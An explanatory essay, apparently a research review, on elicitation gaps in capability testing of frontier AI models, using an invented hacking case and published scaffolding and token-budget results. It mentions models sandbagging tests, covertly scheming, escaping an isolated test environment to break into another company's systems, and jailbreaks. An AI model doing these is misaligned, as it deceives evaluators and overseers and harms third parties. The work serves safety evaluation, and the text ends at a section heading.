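# Elicitation gaps: how far hidden or later-discovered capabilities should weaken a verdict that an AI model is safe

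## What a safety verdict claims and why a test can understate ability

An elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured in an AI model and the ability that realistic further effort could draw out of it. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability on a task, by writing better instructions, giving it tools, letting it work for longer, or training it a little more. Companies and governments test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before release, and some of their conclusions rest on what the models failed to do. If the testers elicited poorly, those failures are weaker evidence that the models lack the ability.

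A safety verdict is a stated conclusion that a model is not catastrophically dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave a recent one in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says it needs stronger precautions. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come well before the danger. But even after seeing a private version of the company's report and a good deal of unpublished data, METR could not say with confidence whether the models had crossed the threshold.

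In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible grounds for a safety verdict into four groups: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, whatever it or its users want; safeguards prevent it from causing one; it reliably behaves well despite being able to do harm; or credible AI advisers vouch for it. An elicitation gap most directly weakens the first, known as the inability argument. It also weakens the argument from safeguards, because developers design safeguards against the abilities they know about.

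### From a test to a verdict

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Joshua Clymer breaks one into four steps in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The developer specifies a measure of the harm, builds a stand-in task, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the harm.

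In an invented case, a developer wants to release a model called Larch but worries that someone with no hacking experience could use it to break into a water utility and cut off a city's supply. The numbers below are made up, but the reasoning follows *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail.

Specifying the harm includes specifying who does it. Goemans and colleagues build each scenario from an attacker, a method and a target. They start with the scenarios that require the least skill, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to enable harder ones. The choice of attacker greatly affects the answer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a novice and a state programme differ greatly in expertise, money and access,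 so the same model may leave one much closer than the other to being able to cause the same harm. Larch's developer asks only whether a novice using Larch would perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up.

Trying this on a real water utility would be irresponsible, so the developer assembles 40 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden inside a deliberately vulnerable computer system. A program can mark the exercises because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. In a trial with human volunteers whose only aid is internet search, novices solve 6 of the 40 on average and apprentices solve 24. The developer sets the threshold at 24.

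Now six testers spend three weeks on elicitation. They put Larch inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent. They also set a token budget, a limit on how many tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write in one attempt, and give Larch two million tokens per exercise. They consider fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples or rewards, but decide they have no time for it. Larch solves 14 exercises.

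Since 14 is well below 24, the developer concludes that Larch cannot raise a novice to apprentice level, and therefore that a novice with Larch cannot cut off the water. That last step leans on two assumptions. The exercises have to resemble real break-ins closely enough that failing one predicts failing the other. And 14 has to be close to the best that Larch can do. Goemans and colleagues make the second assumption a separate claim that the developer must defend, and list two ways for it to be false: the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the test. (Researchers study sandbagging with model organisms, models that they deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can try out detection methods.)

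### Why a failure proves less than a success

If Larch solves an exercise without cheating or leaked answers, it has the ability to solve it, but if it fails, the testers have learned only that it failed with this scaffold, these instructions and two million tokens. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. A model can have the competence and not show it, just as a person who knows the answer can misread the exam question.

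Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failure sets no upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether the testers have elicited the model's best performance. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, apply this to developers' own figures, which an outsider can exceed with a better scaffold, more computing power or different hunches about the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do, made without describing the elicitation behind it, is only a claim about a testing configuration.

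The inability argument needs an upper bound on Larch's ability. Knowing that Larch can solve at least 14 doesn't provide one, because its limit could be 14 or 40.

Barnett and Thiergart come close to saying that no amount of testing could support an inability argument. The Redwood Research essay starts from nearly the opposite position. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound, then discusses when that bound is believable. Clymer and colleagues likewise treat a model's failure after fine-tuning on worked examples as strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies the examples contain.

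Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a bound. Barnett and Thiergart are logically right, since a run of failures never entails that the next attempt will fail. But a search that finds nothing is still evidence, and a more thorough search gives better evidence. Barnett and Thiergart allow that testing for misuse could work in principle if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they doubt that testers currently are. So for misuse, the dispute is about whether the testers' effort exceeds the attackers'.

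### Putting a size on the gap

The definition of the gap gives a simple relation:

reachable ability = measured ability + elicitation gap

Larch scored 14 and the threshold is 24, so the verdict holds for any gap smaller than 10 exercises. A cautious developer would act well before the score reached 24. The safety margin is the distance the developer keeps between a measured ability and the capability threshold to allow for error.

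The relation only keeps track of the terms, but it means that anyone who issues a verdict has to address the last one. That term depends on who makes the further effort and how much they make, so it is not a fixed property of the model. This is why the definition includes the word "realistic".

METR tried to define "realistic" in its elicitation guidelines of March 2024. The guidelines aim to estimate the ability someone could reach with a plausible amount of extra work, without requiring testers to do all of that work. Testers sort the model's failures by how easy they would be to fix. A failure is spurious if, for example, the scaffold accidentally cuts off the task instructions or the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. Testers should fix spurious failures or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a real failure,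 and it stands if good-faith attempts to fix that sort of problem on practice tasks have not worked. Some failures fall in between, such as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but making it hastier would hurt it on other tasks.

Sorting Larch's failures this way could matter a lot. Suppose that five of its 26 failures came from truncated instructions and three from unchecked answers. Counting those eight as successes gives 22 successes, two short of the threshold, before anyone has tried fine-tuning. METR's categories were informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment, so the corrected figure would also be an estimate.

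None of this means the gap is large by default. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that incomplete testing creates uncertainty but does not prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists.

Counts of solved exercises do not transfer from one test to another, so researchers often use more general units. One is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR's researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

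p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p reaches 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; models usually finish them several times faster. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

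A time horizon still depends on elicitation. METR picks a scaffold for each model, fixes spurious failures on a small practice set, runs the model six times on each task up to a token and time limit, and then checks whether the budget was big enough. A METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations puts the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. If better elicitation only doubled a model's horizon, the gain could be hard to tell from noise unless the same testers measured the horizon before and after.

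With units like this, it is more natural to treat the gap as a multiplier. If better elicitation takes a model from a two-hour horizon to a six-hour one, the gap is a factor of three, and the addition in the relation above becomes addition of logarithms. The compute-equivalent gain is also a multiplier. It is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement as a technique applied after training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites gains equivalent to between five and twenty times the training compute. Test-time compute, by contrast, is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, and a larger token budget is one way to increase it.

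### Whose effort the test has to match

The Redwood Research essay distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation aims to set an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to set an upper limit on what the model itself might do once deployed, if real conditions trigger dangerous behaviour that the test did not. The two share most of their techniques, but the reasons to trust their results differ.

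For human adversaries, Clymer proposes comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. If the testers are the more capable group, their result is a reasonable upper limit on what the attackers could get the model to do. The essay gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably better at the work. The open-source community could outdo the contractors, but when it publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it as easily as the terrorists can.

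Larch's developer does less well in this comparison. Six testers working for three weeks put in 18 person-weeks, while one attacker working alone for a year puts in 52. The testers may make up the difference through skill or through advantages the attacker lacks, such as a version of Larch without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can have such advantages, but note that if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), attackers can do nearly everything the testers could. They also doubt that testers can match a nation state, whose abilities are mostly secret. Goemans and colleagues worry more specifically that a state might fine-tune a model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

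The comparison is also hard to make for real assessments. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had ten business days of access and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and called the assessment preliminary. Ten days of outside testing would not exceed the effort of a determined adversary, so any claim to have done so would have to count Anthropic's own work, which outsiders know about mostly from the company. Developers do not always make the comparison explicitly either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this criterion because its policy listed fine-tuning and tool use among its methods but never related them to the effort attackers might make.

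Clymer's comparison also assumes that scaffolds and training methods stay fixed. They improve after release, and no team can match everything the research community will later try. The essay proposes repeating the tests as methods advance, which works as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can still respond.

Generalization-bounding elicitation involves no attacker whose effort the testers could exceed. Suppose the water utility runs Larch as a maintenance agent on its own network and fears that Larch itself will do damage. More testers help only if more effort would uncover the behaviour, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model acting on its own could use abilities that no tester found. Google DeepMind has argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue goals of its own covertly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability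 Safety Case* (2026) sets out the counter-case that the tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked dangerous abilities. Mahran (2026) argues mathematically in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that, in an idealised setting, behavioural tests can show that a model lacks an ability only on the assumption that the model is cooperating. Comparing the testers' effort with an attacker's therefore supports verdicts about misuse much better than verdicts about what a model might do by itself.

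### Bypassed refusals, changed behaviour and new models

A jailbreak gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, but the model's ability to do it may already have been known. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers to comply. As Riegler and colleagues recount, Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak that consisted essentially of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without any bypass. If that is right, the episode showed that the model's refusal was weak, but it did not reveal an elicitation gap. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak at zero when a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result under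 comparable conditions.

Refusals contribute to the gap only when testers mark them as failures. If Larch declined some of the 40 exercises on ethical grounds, its score of 14 is too low, and the first user to get past the refusals will seem to have discovered a new capability. METR classes ethical refusals as spurious failures for this reason.

Surprising behaviour is different from an elicitation gap. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told the models to do this, so the incident is evidence about their tendencies. It is evidence of an elicitation gap only to the extent that the break-in took more skill than earlier tests had found in them.

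Finally, an elicitation gap is a difference between two measurements of the same model, whereas most of the progress in the news comes from new models. The 2025 time-horizon paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are still improving rapidly at abilities that matter for AI research. Better results from later models are not evidence that testers underrated o3. Fine-tuning blurs the line somewhat because it changes the weights. Mahran notes that on a strict view a fine-tuned model is a different system, whereas a new prompt or scaffold is only a new input to the old one. For judging a safety verdict, it makes more sense to count the fine-tuned model as the same system,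 because an attacker who can fine-tune Larch into a capable hacker poses the same danger whatever we call the result.

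## Better prompts, tools and agent software

A language model's weights only assign a probability to each possible next token, given some text. The instructions, the ability to run code and the chance to notice a mistake and try again all come from prompts and software outside the weights. Testers write these, and attackers can rewrite them. A test score therefore measures the model together with the prompts and software used in the test.

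### One exercise, from a single question to an agent

In one of the 40 exercises in the invented Larch case, a folder holds a file of 600 numbers and a note. The numbers encode the hidden string with a simple cipher, and the note hints at the key.

Suppose the testers first paste the numbers into a single question and ask for only the string. Larch must produce the first character of its answer immediately. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so Larch cannot do a long calculation before it starts answering, and it guesses wrong.

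A better prompt has Larch write out its working before answering. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text Larch reads when it produces the next token, just as a person doing long division on paper can look back at the previous line. Larch now recognises the type of cipher but makes an arithmetic error around the fortieth number.

Then the testers add a tool. They tell Larch that it can run Python by writing code between two markers. A program detects the markers, pauses the model, runs the code and pastes the output into the text for Larch to continue from. The arithmetic is now exact. Larch still has no key, because the key is in the note and the testers pasted in only the numbers.

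A scaffold puts all this in a loop. On each turn, the software sends Larch the task and a record of the earlier turns, Larch writes brief reasoning and a command, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the record. This pattern is called ReAct, for reasoning and acting. Larch lists the folder, reads the note and tries a key, which produces gibberish. It then corrects its count, which was off by one, and finds the string on the next try. The scaffold's developer also makes less visible choices, such as how many turns Larch gets, how much of each output it receives, and what to drop when the record outgrows the context window (the most text a model can read at once). More elaborate scaffolds call the same model several times per turn to plan, propose actions and rate them.

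Larch's weights never changed. Each addition removed an obstacle mostly unrelated to knowledge of ciphers, and the additions would not have supplied that knowledge if Larch had lacked it.

Some scaffolds supply knowledge. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) proposes reporting results at increasing levels of guidance, from an open instruction to a broad prompt, a list of skills and finally a scripted pipeline. The model has to discover a method when given only an open instruction, but with a scripted pipeline it just carries out a method that a person has already found. A verdict about misuse has to count results from the scripted pipeline if an attacker could write or download the script. A verdict about what a model might do by itself depends more on results with the least guidance.

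### Converting the gains into training compute

It is hard to say how large these effects are in general, because ten points on a maths test is not the same amount of improvement as ten points on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put the effects on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results for techniques that people apply after a model's main training, sorted the techniques into five overlapping types, and converted each gain into an equivalent amount of training compute. They ran no experiments of their own. The table gives one example of each type.

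| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost per use, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: asking for step-by-step working | over 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10 |
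| Scaffolding | LATS: an agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Better training data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | about 10% | 1 |

The conversion starts with a model that took training compute C and scores p on some benchmark. With the enhancement, the same model scores p\*. The next step is to estimate C′, the training compute at which an unenhanced model would also score p\*. Then

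compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Ideally, all the models would come from one family, and their developers would have balanced size against training data to use compute efficiently. Published results rarely allow this, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a larger unenhanced model that the smaller enhanced one had beaten, which gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement.

Toolformer started from a model of about six billion parameters that took around 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Teaching it to use tools took about 10¹⁹ more. On tests of facts, maths and dates, it then beat GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. That is a gain of more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model trained with about seven times its compute. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even though one of its tools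 was a translation system, so the gain there was 1. Some of the factor of 20 may come from differences in design or data, because Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families.

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. 0.01% of that is $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

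The highest figures are the least reliable. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 when human raters judged the results, but the training had optimised for those ratings, and it brought no gain on many language benchmarks. Researchers also tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well. A gain can be large because extra training compute barely helps on that benchmark, which makes C′ enormous. For many scaffolds the gain cannot be calculated because no C′ exists. For example, a bare model that cannot run code will fail some tasks at any size.

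The gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied together. A factor of 20 from tools, 9 from step-by-step working and 26 from rating candidate answers would come to 4,680, but these were measured on different tasks, and a calculator doesn't help with translation. Even on a single task, techniques often fix the same failures. If written working already prevents an arithmetic error, adding a calculator brings no further improvement there. Davidson and colleagues had few results for combinations, but on a set of school maths problems they estimated a gain of 5 from fine-tuning on cleaned data and only 6 after adding a majority vote over many answers. On a harder maths benchmark the corresponding estimates were 1,700 and 1.2 million, and they regarded some of these estimates as implausibly high. They suspected diminishing returns but could not measure them. The gains also change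 with model size. Step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more, so a factor found on a small model may not hold for a frontier one.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Testers can estimate how much they are likely to miss by taking one model and improving the agent software around it in stages. METR (2024) did this with GPT-4 on 195 tasks in 12 groups. The tasks included programming puzzles, repairing broken servers, building simple web services, estimation problems and difficult science questions with web access. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

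The first agent in the series used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. METR put it in a basic scaffold that could run shell commands and Python, and gave it a short example of how an agent behaves. The next two agents used the same scaffold with the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. After that, METR kept the June model and changed only the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in way of calling tools, then added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision. In the last agent, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

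The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The June release in the same basic scaffold reached 30% (±6), and METR's best scaffold raised that to 38% (±6). OpenAI's training therefore added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. About a year of work on METR's scaffolds added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If we treat the two error ranges as independent, the true gain from scaffolding could be from nothing to about 16 points.

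This suggests the gap is modest for a model whose developer has already trained it to act as an agent. Scaffold authors try to keep the model in the right format, get it to choose sensible next steps and make it respond to errors, and OpenAI's training had already taught the model much of this. But anyone who tested a raw model and stopped at 5% would have missed most of what it could do. METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model for instruction-following and basic agency before evaluating it.

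The experiment also showed that the choice of scaffold can easily make an agent worse. METR ran the same model with two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold.

METR had reasons to think its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks at a difficulty where these agents would perform differently, and it included some groups of tasks only after seeing a related model succeed on them at least once. It also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so the 5% may be unfairly low. That would inflate the estimated gain from OpenAI's training, but not the 8 points from scaffolding.

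Other reasons suggest that better elicitation could improve the model more than METR's results show, and these matter more for a safety verdict. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have trained the model less and left more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, without access to the weights. Its choice of techniques was also somewhat idiosyncratic and left out obvious ones, such as training the model on human demonstrations. METR expected that substantial further improvement was possible.

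### Redesigned agents and published cyber scores

Several groups have re-run published hacking tests with the same model in a better scaffold, and some of their gains dwarf METR's 8 points.

Meta released *CYBERSECEVAL 2* in April 2024. Part of it tests whether a model can find an input that makes a small, deliberately flawed program misbehave. Models did poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that then-current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But the test conditions were close to those of Larch's first attempt. The model received a source file and had to return an answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning.

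Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, ran the same tests in a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model room to reason, a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers, for up to 16 steps per attempt. On one of the two groups of tests, Meta had reported a score of 0.05 out of 1 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 when they repeated the original procedure. In Naptime the same model scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Extra attempts explain only a little of the improvement, since the model scored 0.20 with twenty attempts using the original prompt.

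The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a single attempt rose only from 0.01 to 0.04. Glazunov and Brand thought that a model needs a certain level of ability to use so many tools, but they also noticed that their prompt never said the exercise required exploiting a flaw. When they added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts, so part of the apparent lack of ability came from a badly explained task.

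The same scaffold helped GPT-4 Turbo much less on the other half of the tests. Naptime raised the model's score in a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.36, but the score reached 0.32 without Naptime once Glazunov and Brand made crashes easier to detect. They also found and removed an unintended easy solution in some of the programs. After that, the model scored 0.32 with Naptime and 0.26 without it in one attempt, and 0.55 with it and 0.32 without it in twenty. Glazunov and Brand did not take even the perfect score on the first half as proof that the model was a dangerous hacker, because every test program had a known flaw within easy reach, while real research involves working out where to look in a large system.

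*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high-school students. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, built the agent and compared its score with the 29% from an earlier Google DeepMind test. DeepMind had tested a different model, Gemini 1.0, so the difference between the two scores is not an elicitation gap.

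The paper's experiments include a fairer comparison. With a scaffold in the benchmark's original style, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 exercises (30%) in one attempt and 43 (50%) in ten. With the redesigned scaffold and GPT-4o as the only model, it solved 79 (92%) in five attempts. The redesign therefore added at least 36 exercises beyond what repeated attempts alone achieved.

The changes were mundane. The old scaffold showed the model only its last five steps and the first 500 characters of each output, and stopped it after ten turns, often when it had found the string but not yet submitted it. The new one kept the full history, showed 3,500 characters of each output, allowed up to 30 turns, installed software that the model had tried to use, and made it write commands in a reliable format. Turtayev and colleagues then undid three of these changes one at a time in their best agent, which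 had solved 81 exercises. Going back to ten turns reduced the total by four, leaving out the extra software reduced it by three, and dropping the reliable format reduced it by eight. Many of the original failures were therefore spurious, as METR's elicitation guidelines use the term.

Leaked answers may have helped too. The agent sometimes submitted a string that belonged to a different exercise, and when Turtayev and colleagues told it to answer without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy. GPT-4o had presumably seen the same leaked material when it scored 30%, so leakage cannot account for the whole rise, but more turns and attempts give a model more chances to submit a memorised answer. The agent also had a simpler design than *EnIGMA*, for which Abramovich and colleagues had built interactive tools, and it beat EnIGMA's 72% on the same benchmark without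 those tools.

Attackers may not need to design the improvements themselves. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how far someone could improve a hacking agent with a small computing budget and no outside knowledge or stronger model. The study used an open model with 32 billion parameters and allowed five kinds of change: more attempts, more turns per attempt, rewriting the prompt after each failure, fine-tuning on the agent's own successes, and having the model redesign its own scaffold. Eight hours on one high-end chip, costing under $36, raised the agent's score on 36 InterCode exercises set aside for testing from 58% to above 81%.

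Rewriting the prompt worked best. After each failed attempt, the model read the record of what had gone wrong and wrote new advice for itself, which took one extra call and beat plain repetition. The main gain mixes better elicitation with extra attempts, because the 58% is a single-attempt score. Wei and colleagues point out that retrying works only against a target that the attacker can reset or copy. If a login page locks after several failures, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing for a smaller gain. The redesigned scaffolds improved on average, but their scores varied widely from one version to the next.

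The main difference between these studies and METR's is probably the starting point. METR's basic agent could already run commands and read the results. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* allowed neither, and the original InterCode scaffold cut off most of what the model needed to see. The large gains came mostly from fixing poor test conditions, so failures in a published test are better evidence of inability if the model could run code, see the full output and correct itself.

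### Whether scaffolds still matter for models trained as agents

All these models are now old, and developers have since trained newer models heavily to work as agents. This training could shrink the gap, because the models would need less help, or widen it, because more capable models could do more with good tools.

The gap seems to have shrunk on software tasks. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source programs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison is rough because the narrower range covers only three scaffolds and mixes two models. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents ("harness" is another word for scaffold), notes that a deliberately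 minimal scaffold reached about 74% on a checked version of the benchmark. It also cites an experiment in which software evolved a scaffold from almost nothing. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, but the evolved instructions on their own lowered the score by 2.3.

The most direct test is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Sceptics had suggested that METR's generic scaffolds were holding models back, because Anthropic and OpenAI optimised their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, its scaffold that compares several proposed actions before each step. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in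 only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests run without a human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also called its adaptations of the products rough and thought better prompting could improve them moderately. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so a tester who used one scaffold for every model would underrate some of them. Because time horizon estimates are noisy, a comparison like this could easily miss a real improvement of, say, 30%.

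The evidence looks different outside software. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five recent models on 139 general-assistant questions involving browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model ran in a ReAct loop, in a scaffold with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and in one that wrote a full plan before acting. Starace preregistered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, the difference between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. The prediction failed because the most capable Anthropic model depended more on the scaffold than Anthropic's other models did.

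The 28-point difference probably overstates what a careful safety test would miss. Starace turned off every model's reasoning mode to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly make up for that. The ReAct loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison is partly between tools. The figure also excludes runs that hit a software defect, and counting those as failures cuts the difference for Opus to 14 points. That is still more than METR gained in 2024, even though Starace's models are far better trained as agents than METR's were.

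*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) also finds that the choice of scaffold matters more for a stronger model. On its scientific research tasks, the weaker MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied much more, and were higher in a minimalist scaffold than in Claude Code (62.2%) or another feature-rich scaffold (64.6%). If that holds generally, testers could underrate a recent model not only by giving it too few tools, as they could with GPT-4, but also by giving it too many instructions.

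Researchers disagree about whether changing the scaffold can change which model ranks highest. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the rankings reversed from one scaffold to another, while Starace cites one covering 33 scaffolds in which the order stayed stable even as scores moved. The order hardly matters for a safety verdict, because a capability threshold is a fixed level and a change of scaffold can move a model past it without changing the model's rank.

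RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a large combined effect of better models and better agent software on hacking. In RAND's research with human participants, people found the harder capture-the-flag exercises very difficult even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND reports that users without expertise can now solve all of them with an agent such as Claude Code. Because both the models and the software changed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement the August 2025 models could have achieved with a good scaffold.

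Larch's 14 out of 40 came from a single scaffold. A gain of 8 percentage points, as in METR's experiment, would add about three exercises and would not change the verdict. A gain of 28 points would add eleven and take Larch to 25, just past the threshold of 24. Neither gain reliably carries over to another test, but the developer can learn more by running the exercises in several scaffolds that work in different ways. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software bugs. The best one fixed 147, and at least one of the five fixed 184. Running the best scaffold five times would probably have fixed some of those extra 37, so the developer should give a single scaffold the same number of attempts for comparison. If the other scaffolds then add only an exercise or two, a new scaffold is less likely to add eleven, at least if it resembles those the testers tried.

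## Larger computing budgets for each attempt

Larch's testers stopped every attempt at two million tokens, so Larch may still have been working on some of the 26 exercises it failed. A tight limit on test-time compute can give a model a low score on tasks it could complete with a larger budget.

A budget of two million tokens allows less work than it might seem, because Larch rereads the record of earlier turns each time it acts, and the tokens it rereads count toward the budget. Once that record is 50,000 tokens long, each further turn uses at least 50,000 tokens, so a fresh budget of two million would cover at most 40 such turns.

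### How a model spends a larger budget

The simplest way to use a larger budget is to run the model for longer. Eventually the record of the run no longer fits in the context window, so the scaffold has the model summarize its earlier work and continue from the summary, which testers call compaction. Larch's summary might list the passwords it has tried and the weaknesses it has ruled out, but omit the exact outputs.

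The testers can also let Larch keep working after it submits an answer, so that it can correct the answer or try another approach. Or they can split the budget among ten independent copies of Larch and count the exercise as solved if any copy finds the string. A single long run can build on its partial results, but with independent copies, a bad early decision affects only the copy that made it.

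Long tasks need larger token budgets than short ones. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take, across 78 of its own hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. The fitted relation was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise much faster than the fitted relation predicts, so the direction of the relation is more reliable than either set of numbers.

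Suppose Larch needs 400,000 tokens for an exercise that takes a person one hour. With those exponents, it would need between 2.3 and 4.8 million tokens for a twelve-hour exercise. The two-million-token cap easily allows the first exercise but makes the second impossible, however good Larch is at hacking. A fixed cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most to a safety verdict.

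### Fifty million tokens per attempt

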